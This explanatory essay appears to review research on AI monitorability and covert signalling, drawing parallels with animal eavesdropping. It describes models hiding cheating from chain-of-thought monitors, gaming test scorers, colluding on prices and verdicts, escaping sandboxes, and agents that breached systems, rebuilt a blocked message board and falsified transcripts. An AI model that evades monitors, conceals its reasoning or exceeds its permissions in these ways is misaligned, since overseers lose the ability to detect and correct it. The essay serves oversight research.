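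When researchers tested seven standard learning algorithms in all 28 possible pairings, including each algorithm against itself, 25 pairings had reached competitive prices after 10 million rounds. The results for language models depended on how the researchers used them. Models that set a price every round after reading the full record of past prices, including their rival's, could keep prices high when they played each other. Models that saw only a summary, and chose probabilities for a range of prices every 25 rounds, moved towards competitive prices. Because the two arrangements differed in several ways, the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered most.

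Some mixed pairs settled into a less stable pattern. One model held its price high, and the other regularly undercut it enough to win customers, while both prices stayed above cost. An overseer looking for two matching, steady prices would miss this. Bichler and colleagues conclude that auditors have to examine the model, its instructions, and how a company uses it.

An overseer might instead read the reasoning that language models write before they set a price. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested nine models in markets with two or three sellers and found that this isn't enough on its own. The most collusive model accurately reported its intention to cooperate, but the structure of its reasoning did not match how it set prices. The model whose reasoning best matched its behaviour also kept prices above the competitive level, so accurate reasoning is not evidence of competitive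 pricing.

### Finding the cause of high prices

A test of outcomes can detect coordination whether agents use open messages, covert messages or no messages. But it needs a reliable estimate of what independent sellers would charge, and it doesn't reveal why prices are high.

This problem appears in Bichler and colleagues' experiment, which measured prices on a scale from 0, the cost of the product, to 1, the highest price allowed. Two sellers using an algorithm called UCB, which tries options that look promising or that it knows little about, ended up at 0.93. An outcome test would flag this pair, even though each seller learned only from its own profits and did not use its rival's prices. *Who Leads and Who Collects* also cites research in which prices rose for every seller when only some adopted faster pricing technology.

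If prices stay high after an overseer starts fining messages, the sellers may be signalling covertly, colluding tacitly or simply learning badly. An overseer that can rerun the agents could start to tell these apart with the rewording test. If that shows no sign of a covert signal, the overseer could hide each seller's past prices from the other and let the market continue. A fall in prices would suggest that the sellers had relied on watching each other, although losing this information can also disrupt an agent for unrelated reasons.

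The overseer could also fine high prices directly. This would reduce the reward from tacit collusion, which a fine on messages cannot do. But it would also penalise sellers whose prices were high because their costs had risen, unless the overseer could observe those costs.

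## What happens to a model's readable reasoning when a monitor's verdict is part of training?

Language models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A developer can train a model against a monitor by having the monitor read this text for signs of misbehaviour and lowering the model's reward whenever the monitor flags something. This penalty puts the same pressure on the model as the overseer's fine put on the two sellers, but there is no second agent.

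The chain of thought works partly as a message from the model to itself, because the model reads it back while writing its answer. When one of two sellers changes their shared code, they lose money until the other learns the new one. But a single network writes the reasoning and uses it, so training can change how it does both at once. If the model can manage without a written plan, it can also leave it out.

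### Penalising reasoning that reveals cheating

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known experiment of this kind in March 2025. Their models wrote code that had to pass automatic tests, and some learned to get around the tests instead of solving the problem. When the researchers penalised reasoning that revealed the cheating, the models kept cheating and the monitor caught less of it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites the experiment as evidence that such penalties push models to hide bad intentions rather than change their behaviour.

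A later experiment in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens over the course of training. The researchers gave a small language model short programming problems, each with two visible tests, and full reward for passing both. A third, hidden test let them tell general solutions from code that fitted only the visible tests. They had first trained the model on some examples of cheating so that it would try both approaches. The monitor, another language model, read the problem and the chain of thought but not the code.

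When the reward also depended on the monitor's verdict, cheating fell for about the first 400 of 1,500 training steps. Then the model learned to cheat without alerting the monitor, and cheating returned. A developer who had stopped at step 400 would have thought the penalty had worked. The replicator equation suggests a reason for the delay before cheating returned. If concealed cheating was rare at first, honest solutions would have gained most from the decline of open cheating, until concealed cheating became common enough to replace them.

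A calculation with invented numbers shows when a penalty favours concealment. Suppose honest attempts earn 0.5 on average, because the problems are hard, while cheating earns 1. The monitor flags 90% of cheating attempts whose reasoning reveals the cheating, 10% of those whose reasoning doesn't, and no honest attempts. The table includes a model that cheats just as well without writing down its plan, and one whose average reward from cheating drops to 0.8 if it leaves the plan out.

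| Penalty per flag | Open cheating | Concealed cheating, plan not needed | Concealed cheating, plan useful | Honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 4 | −2.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 6 | −4.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

If the model doesn't need the plan, concealed cheating is the best choice for any penalty above 0 and below 5. If the plan is useful, concealed cheating is best only for penalties between 0.25 and 3.

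### Is the plan hidden or missing?

When a monitor stops catching a model that still cheats, the reasoning may contain the plan in a form the monitor can't read, or it may no longer contain the plan at all. Only the first would be a covert signal. Anwar and colleagues' measurements help to tell these apart. They estimated the mutual information between the chain of thought and the answer, which is how much the reasoning reveals about the answer beyond what the prompt already does. For each answer, the estimate is

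log p(answer given its own reasoning) − log [average of p(answer given each of 16 chains of thought)]

where the model wrote all 16 chains of thought for the same prompt. If an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and an average of 0.2 across all 16, the estimate is log 4, or about 1.4. If the answer is equally likely after every chain of thought, the estimate is zero.

The probabilities come from the model itself, so a code that only this model could use would still count as information. But when the researchers added the monitor's verdict to the reward, the mutual information and the monitor's accuracy fell together, with a correlation of 0.84 on the programming problems. The penalty therefore seems to have made the reasoning less informative, with little sign of a hidden code. This is more like two sellers who stop sending messages but keep their prices high than two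 who switch to a covert signal.

A better monitor can't recover information that isn't there. Anwar and colleagues prove that reading the chain of thought can improve the best possible monitor's accuracy, compared with reading only the prompt, by at most

√(2I)

where I is the information the reasoning provides about whether the model is cheating. If I is 0.005, the improvement is at most 10 percentage points.

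The reasoning remained easy to read. Another language model rated its clarity at 4.0 out of 4 both with and without the penalty, and rated how fully it explained the answer at 0.8 without the penalty and 1.7 with it. Someone who checked only whether the reasoning looked clear and complete might have thought the penalty had improved it.

### Reasoning can become uninformative without a penalty

The same researchers also ran two mathematical tasks with flawed scoring. In both, the monitor's accuracy dropped sharply even when its verdict played no part in the reward. Adding the verdict to the reward as a penalty made the reasoning even less informative, although cheating increased more slowly. The runs without the penalty show that it caused only part of the loss.

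Yan and Hewitt (2026) studied rewards that depend only on the answer in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They trained three models on three tasks, once with a correct reward and once with a flawed one. In one task, for example, the prompt set a word limit but the flawed reward favoured answers that exceeded it. Models trained with the flawed reward cheated in 87% of cases on average, compared with 5% for models trained with the correct one. A monitor that read their reasoning flagged only 18% of the cheating. The models reasoned mostly about what the prompt asked for, even though their answers followed the reward.

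Monitorability started low in these experiments and stayed low as cheating became more common, although the paper's title says that flawed rewards degrade it. The models may never have needed to write about the behaviour that earned the reward. A monitor would then miss that behaviour even though nothing in the training favoured evading the monitor.

Penalising only what appears in a model's answer can also change its reasoning. Yan and Hewitt cite a 2025 study by Drori and colleagues that found this. The likely reason is that the same network produces both, so training it not to mention something in its answers may also make it less likely to mention it in its reasoning. Hadida and colleagues reported in 2026 that this effect can carry over to tasks the model did not train on. Hiding the reasoning from the monitor therefore does not fully protect the reasoning from the effects of penalties.

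Developers may also reward shorter reasoning, because it takes less computing. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained a model this way for 200 steps. On a set of difficult science questions, the combined score for the clarity and completeness of its reasoning fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. No monitor was involved, as with the compact codes in *GlossoGen*.

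### Training that keeps reasoning informative

Penalising a model's reasoning doesn't always lead to obfuscation. Yan and Hewitt also cite Kaufmann and colleagues, who found that reasoning becomes obfuscated when the reward for the reasoning conflicts with the reward for the answer. In the programming experiment, the tests rewarded cheating while the monitor penalised reasoning that revealed it, so a model could satisfy both by cheating without revealing it in its reasoning. If the tests had caught the cheating, this conflict would have disappeared.

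When Anwar and colleagues added a reward for mutual information to the programming experiment, the model gradually stopped cheating and the monitor remained accurate, even though the monitor's verdict was still part of the model's reward. On the mathematical problems, cheating never became common. On the third task, writing mathematical statements in a formal language, cheating was less common but did not disappear.

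Their later study used similar training to repair a model that had already learned to evade a monitor. Before the extra training, the monitor flagged 1.4% of the model's cheating and 2.9% of its other answers, so a flag was, if anything, evidence against cheating. Afterward, it flagged 37.4% of cheating and 3.9% of other answers. Training that only made the reasoning longer raised the share of cheating flagged to just 3.9%, so length explains little of the improvement. The monitor still missed most of the cheating, so it's safer to avoid the damage than to try to repair it.

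Yan and Hewitt tried a more direct fix. They had a language model work out what the flawed reward favoured, then trained new models to state this in their reasoning. The monitor then caught 85% of cheating instead of 18%, but it also raised more false alarms. Cheating fell only from 87% to 79%, because the flawed reward remained.

### What changes as models become more capable

Until recently, there was good evidence that ordinary training did not make reasoning much harder to monitor. At the end of 2025, Guan, Wang and colleagues found in *Monitoring Monitorability* that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability, even in the most advanced models of the time. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at following instructions about what to include in their chains of thought, which suggested that they would also struggle to evade a monitor.

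By November, the outlook was worse. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) studied two abilities that could make OpenAI's models harder to monitor. The first, solving problems without writing any reasoning, improved with some architecture changes and as models got better at predicting text during pretraining, the first stage of training. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of the link with pretraining. The second, controllability, is the ability to follow instructions about what the reasoning should contain. It increased with reinforcement learning and with training on text written by other models.

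OpenAI's March study found that controllability fell with more post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning, so the effect may depend on the models or the kind of training. Wang and colleagues also call both measures imperfect. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) supports this caution, because the relationship between controllability and monitorability across 12 models varied with the instruction and the test.

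In December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models monitorable were weakening. According to the technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, some were weakening faster than AISI had expected. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the main figures. Without writing any reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematical problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a previous best of about 6 minutes.

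AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can do, while a monitor read only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes runs in which it refused to try, which were 64% of its total. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

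None of these tests compared training with and without a penalty, so they don't show that monitoring caused the decline. Better pretraining can make the reasoning less informative to a monitor even when training includes no penalty. But greater capability could also strengthen the effect of a penalty. A model that no longer needs to write down its plan loses nothing by leaving it out, so in the payoff calculation a much smaller penalty is enough to favour concealed cheating.

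Reasoning still reveals a great deal. The same news report describes OpenAI agents that tried to alter records of their own activity and weaken monitoring of internal work, and their reasoning in these cases was transparent. METR, an independent evaluator, found no evidence that agents had successfully tampered with their reasoning.

### A monitor that only observes

A monitor that reads the chain of thought without affecting the reward creates no selection pressure through training. Two chains of thought that lead to the same answer earn the same reward even if the monitor flags only one of them, so training does not favour the unflagged one. The first row of the payoff table shows that, with no penalty, concealing the plan is worth at most as much as revealing it.

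Developers can still use such a monitor to stop an agent or investigate what it did. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI has said chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught its agents' unauthorised activity in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, if the monitoring had been running.

Developers can accidentally train on a monitor's verdict. In May 2026, Carroll and colleagues at OpenAI published an investigation of cases where graders were mistakenly given chains of thought. Developers also let the monitor influence training when they remove flagged transcripts from the next model's data, even if they don't reduce any reward. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) treats how to monitor agents without giving them an incentive to obfuscate or evade as a separate part of the problem.

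A model that knows it is being observed can also change its behaviour without any training. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when researchers told them that a monitor was watching. In 96% of runs in one AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Announcing a monitor could therefore make a model's reasoning less revealing, even if the monitor's verdicts never affected the reward.

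### Selection by developers

Developers may also use a monitor's findings to decide which models to keep. Suppose a company trains ten versions of a model. Six are honest, three cheat openly and one cheats without revealing it. A monitor that played no part in training flags the three open cheaters, and the company discards them. The share of versions that cheat falls from 40% to 14%, but the only cheater left is the one the monitor can't detect.

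This selection is much weaker than training against the monitor. The company used ten verdicts and could choose only among versions it already had. The programming experiment used at least 16 chains of thought in each of 1,500 steps, for a total of at least 24,000 verdicts, and each step could make concealment slightly more common. The difference shrinks if the company keeps adjusting its training and retraining until the monitor finds nothing. Nobody seems to have measured how strongly real developers' choices select for models that evade monitors.

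Developers could instead choose to protect readable reasoning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, urge them to consider how their decisions affect it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of rejecting a new algorithm that would make a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible. Davies and Bearman point out that a company may hesitate to give up such an advantage unless its competitors do the same, and they propose that companies publish regular measurements of monitorability. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra was substantially less monitorable than its earlier models, but released it anyway.

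## How far does the animal evidence carry over to trained agents?

Trained agents differ from frogs and crickets in how they find new signals, how quickly they learn and what happens when they are caught. Some of these differences make covert signalling more likely than the animal evidence suggests, while others make it less likely, mainly because an overseer can do things that a predator can't.

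### Where new signals come from

Mutations arise whether or not they would help, and Kauai's crickets sang for more than a decade before a mutation silenced them. Small networks that have to invent a code from scratch explore almost as blindly. Liu and Xia's pairs of networks never found a covert code, although one would have earned them a much higher reward than they were getting.

Language models start with more knowledge to draw on. According to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, their training text includes textbook accounts of how a few competing firms set prices. It also describes the schemes people use to deceive each other, as Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) write in *Lessons from a Chimp*. The frequency of a covert signal, x in the replicator equation, may therefore be above zero before anyone imposes a penalty.

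Language models can even respond to a penalty they have only read about. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing whether agents could exploit software flaws, and each agent was supposed to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they looked for ways to get the automatic scorer to pass them anyway. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the scorer worked.

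After reading a paper about the test, the agents believed the scorer would check their transcripts for cheating. As far as METR knows, OpenAI never used such a check. The agents still looked for ways to falsify their transcripts, and METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. Natural selection can't produce defenses against an enemy that isn't yet present, because it acts only once the enemy has begun to affect which animals survive and breed.

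Prior knowledge can also hold agents back. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied a game designed by Shi and colleagues in which two language-model agents each complete a task and then accept or reject the other's work. An agent may accept work only after reading its complete log, but the log is too long to send, so an agent that obeys this rule has to reject everything. Agents earn points for correct verdicts, and the work is correct 87% of the time, so an obedient agent repeatedly gets feedback that it was wrong.

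In the first round, every agent obeyed the rule. By the sixth, every untrained agent had accepted work without the log at least once. The agents didn't hide this, so the collusion was open. It also developed much faster than flatwing, which took up to 20 generations to spread among the crickets. Speed helps agents find covert signals if the overseer updates its monitor slowly, but a monitor can also be changed much faster than a fly's hearing can evolve.

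### Understanding a new signal

A new animal signal usually needs both a change in the sender and a suitable response from a receiver with different genes. It helped rattling crickets that Hawaiian females already approached unfamiliar songs. Two copies of one language model have the same training, so one may well correctly interpret a hint from the other. They can also explain a code to each other in plain language. Both advantages reduce the start-up problem from the payoff model.

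Experiments on tacit collusion give some idea of how much similarity between agents matters. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, two patient copies of a language model kept prices 22% above the competitive level, and a larger and a smaller model kept them 21% above it. When a language model faced a Q-learning agent, which has no language, prices were only 2% to 8% above that level. The researchers think the Q-learning agent couldn't interpret the language model's cooperative prices. If the same is true of covert messages, similar ways of interpreting signals may matter more than equal ability.

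Animals and trained agents also differ in how closely their interests align. Mates both gain from mating, but a female may do better by rejecting a particular male. Relatives share only some of their genes. Two agents trained on a common reward have no such conflict, and Noble's simulations suggest that this favours faint signals. But even copies of the same agent can have conflicting interests if training credits each copy only with its own reward. A copy then has no incentive to help another when helping would lower that reward.

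Some of OpenAI's agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, much as a ground squirrel risks its life to warn others. But METR notes that agents sometimes did this when they believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. These agents had little to lose, so their behaviour is weak evidence that copies of a model care about each other's success.

### What the listener wants

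A parasitic fly needs crickets to keep singing, so selection favours flies that can follow the song when it changes. *Tactics of evasion* places eavesdroppers on a range from opportunists to specialists, and the pressure an eavesdropper exerts depends partly on how much it relies on the signaller.

An overseer wants the signalling to stop, so when the monitor's flags disappear, the overseer may conclude that the fine has worked and leave the monitor as it is. A predator that could no longer detect its prey's signals would go hungry, so covert signals could last longer against a satisfied overseer than against a specialised predator. But an overseer who investigates can replay decisions, examine the agents' internal states, erase their memories or change the task.

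OpenAI's first attempt to stop its agents from communicating failed. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI cleared one message board, fixed the flaw that had made it possible and resumed training. Two days later, the agents had built another by a completely different method.

This looks like a move to a private channel in response to monitoring, but OpenAI had removed a channel rather than penalised agents for using it. OpenAI's training may also have encouraged the behaviour. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), agents in one training run increasingly learned to probe and exploit their environment. In a summary with the same title as METR's report, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive humans. The second board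 shows that closing one channel may not be enough, but it isn't clear evidence that penalties select for covert signals.

### Is an attack like a fine?

The payoff model uses the same symbol, L, for a predator's attack and an overseer's fine. An animal can't lose more in an attack than the offspring it would otherwise have had, so a male near the end of his life has little to lose by calling. But an overseer can set a fine higher than anything an agent could earn, which can make silence the best choice as long as the monitor sometimes catches covert signals.

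Killing a frog teaches it nothing, and the population changes because other frogs survive to breed. A fined agent can try something else in the next round, so thousands of fines can shape one agent's behaviour. Fines therefore select for covert signals more efficiently than deaths do, provided the agent learns which action caused each fine.

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tested fines in a shorter version of Shi and colleagues' game. For each of three models, Cahyono saved the histories of 15 pairs that had begun to collude, then restarted every pair under different conditions. The table shows how often both agents accepted work without the log over the next four or five rounds.

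| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Unexplained fine | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Fine with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Rewards end, and agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Rewards end, and both memories are erased | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The fine was 10 points, as much as an agent earned for a correct verdict, but it had no significant effect without an explanation. Adding an explanation helped greatly with one model and much less with the others. The agents had only four rounds to respond to the fines, and their networks didn't change, so training with the same fines might have had a larger effect. Cahyono also selected pairs that had started colluding within ten rounds, and pairs that took longer to start might have stopped more easily.

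Behaviour can outlast its original purpose in animals too. *The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours* describes rattlesnakes on the island of Santa Catalina that still twitch their tails, though their vestigial rattles can't make the usual warning sound. In Cahyono's agents, the habit depended on memory, so erasing the memory ended it. An overseer couldn't expect erasing memory to work if training had built the habit into the network itself.

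Removing a sender affects crickets and trained agents differently. When flies kill singing crickets, silent males father more of the next generation. Cahyono replaced one member of each colluding pair with a fresh copy of the same model, with none of the pair's history. While the rewards continued, collusion returned within five rounds in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were fresh. For Gemini, it returned in 13 of 15 runs, compared with 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs always colluded again, even when both agents were fresh.

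After the rewards ended, the newcomers never accepted unverified work, although their partners often still did. So replacing one agent stopped the pair from colluding only when the newcomer had no reward to learn from.

Replacing a flagged agent with a fresh copy does not select for covert signals, because the copy is the same whichever agent the monitor caught. Replacement also leaves the incentive to collude in place. If a developer instead trains the next model on the behaviour of agents the monitor did not flag, removal works more like predation and favours whatever the monitor missed.

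### Which cases do researchers notice?

The strongest objection to using the animal evidence is that biologists are more likely to notice a strange quiet song than one that disappeared long ago, and they can't observe a signal that eavesdroppers prevented from evolving. Suppose, with invented numbers, that eavesdroppers reach 100 species, of which 40 keep signalling openly, 40 lose their signals and 20 become covert. If biologists identify all the covert cases, half of the open ones and a tenth of the losses, they will count 20 covert cases, 20 open ones and 4 losses. Covert signalling will appear to be the result in 45% of species, when the true figure is 20%.

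The published record has other gaps. Zuk and Kolluru (1998) noted that most known cases of enemies exploiting mating signals involved sound or smell. Bernal and colleagues describe signal loss as an extreme outcome known from few cases, but it is also the hardest to detect afterwards. White and colleagues say direct replications are "vanishingly rare" in their field. Even well-known results can be unreliable, as *Meta-analysis challenges a textbook example of status signalling and demonstrates publication bias* found for a signal of social rank.

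So we can't use the animal evidence to estimate how often eavesdropping leads to covert signals. It is better evidence of which conditions favour them, because some studies include populations where the change did not happen. Mainland crickets still sing despite the fly, and swordtails that live with few predators reflect little ultraviolet. The objection also applies less to the Hawaiian crickets, because biologists were studying their song before it changed and could have recorded any outcome.

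AI research has a similar problem, because many experiments reward secrecy or tell agents to collude, so the results show what agents can do rather than what they tend to do. Summerfield and colleagues at AISI make this criticism of research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. They compare it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, which produced impressive anecdotes. When Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of a chimpanzee called Nim, he found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted its signs.

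Summerfield and colleagues give an example in which researchers told models to answer some questions wrongly, and the models did. This could simply show that models follow instructions. Results can also depend on how a scenario is worded. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) offered agents a secret advantage over their competitors. Agents accepted advantages that they called unfair, and whether they refused the same advantage depended on how the researchers described it. A single acceptance rate from such an experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often agents would collude elsewhere.

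A better test is whether agents favour their partners without being instructed to, which Nakamura and colleagues call unprompted collusion. The OpenAI incident partly answers the objection, since nobody designed it to produce secret communication. But the impossible tasks put the agents under unusual pressure, and METR analysed only agents that had used the message board, out of tens of thousands OpenAI launched. Controlled training can avoid this selection bias if researchers report every run. Liu and Xia did so, and none of their 40 pairs developed a covert code.

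### What an overseer can change

In the payoff model, an overseer can reduce B, the gain from collusion. This lowers the payoff from covert signals more than from open ones if the effort of composing them stays the same. In the pricing example, with the monitor that catches 50% of open and 10% of covert announcements, covert signalling is never the best choice if the gain falls from 10 to 2.5 or less.

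Cahyono's results suggest making this change early. None of the 45 pairs that never received rewards colluded in ten rounds, but ending the rewards later often failed to stop collusion. Another approach is to make betrayal profitable. *Breaking the Secret* (2026) proposes that agents pay a deposit, which they lose if the system manager verifies that they colluded. The money would then go to agents that report others. Such payments could encourage false reports, so someone would have to check each report.

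Adding competitors can also reduce the gain from collusion, but not reliably. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, prices were higher with three sellers than with two, at 36% above the competitive level, but only 3% above it with five. Mixing different models may not help much. When Cahyono replaced one colluder with a different model and left the rewards unchanged, collusion returned in 69 of 90 runs.

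The overseer can also raise the chance of detection, but it has to monitor several channels at once. Liu and Xia's pairs moved to a side route when the monitor mostly watched the main one, and kept communicating openly when it watched both. Broad coverage is expensive. METR used about $400,000 in computing credits for its investigation, relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable, and still lacked a small part of the communication. More monitors also produce more false alarms. If five monitors each wrongly flag 1% of innocent agents and their mistakes are independent, together they wrongly flag almost 5%.

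An easy-to-use, legitimate channel can remove the reason to break a rule. When Cahyono let agents send complete logs and gave them faulty work to check, former colluders accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. Agents with erased memories never accepted it. Allowing complete logs was the most effective change that let agents keep their memories, but Cahyono knew what had caused the collusion because the cause was built into the game.

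Having a channel doesn't guarantee that agents use it properly. In Luo and colleagues' version, untrained agents that could send complete logs still accepted work without them in 35% of verdicts, even by a lenient check. A legitimate channel also does little to discourage agents with illegitimate aims, such as sellers who want to keep prices high, and could even give them another place to hide messages.

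Judging outcomes as well as messages helps address collusion that needs no messages. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* argues that regulators should measure prices, because high prices harm customers whatever the agents' reasoning. But rewarding the wrong outcome can cause collusion, as in Shi and colleagues' game, where the agents learned to skip the evidence because their partners' work was usually correct.

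Luo and colleagues calculated what it would take to fix this with a larger penalty. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, with an extra penalty λ (lambda) for accepting faulty work. Accepting without evidence still pays best when the chance that the work is correct is greater than

(2 + λ)/(4 + λ)

λ has to be more than about 11 if 87% of the work is correct, and more than 36 if 95% is correct. More capable agents would therefore need ever larger penalties.

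Their alternative was to reward agents for following the evidence. An agent always lost a point for accepting without the log but lost nothing for rejecting without it. This training reduced the share of rounds in which both agents accepted without the log from 65% to 1%. It also worked when a trained agent was paired with an untrained one. When the researchers trained only the checking and communication, the agents' success at their own tasks fell from 85.8% to 80.8%. Rewarding the tasks separately prevented this drop. The method also needs evidence that a program can check and agents can't alter, so it would have had trouble with OpenAI's falsified transcripts.

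Finally, an overseer can keep some monitors out of training so that they don't select for covert signals, just as a predator that listens but never attacks doesn't. A newly trained monitor can also detect what the old one misses, as the retrained observers did in Abadi and Andersen's experiment.

The overseer can't use this monitor's verdicts to correct the agents during training without losing the benefit. The overseer may also have to keep the monitor's details private, since OpenAI's agents prepared for a check they had only read about. But secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to test whether the monitor works.
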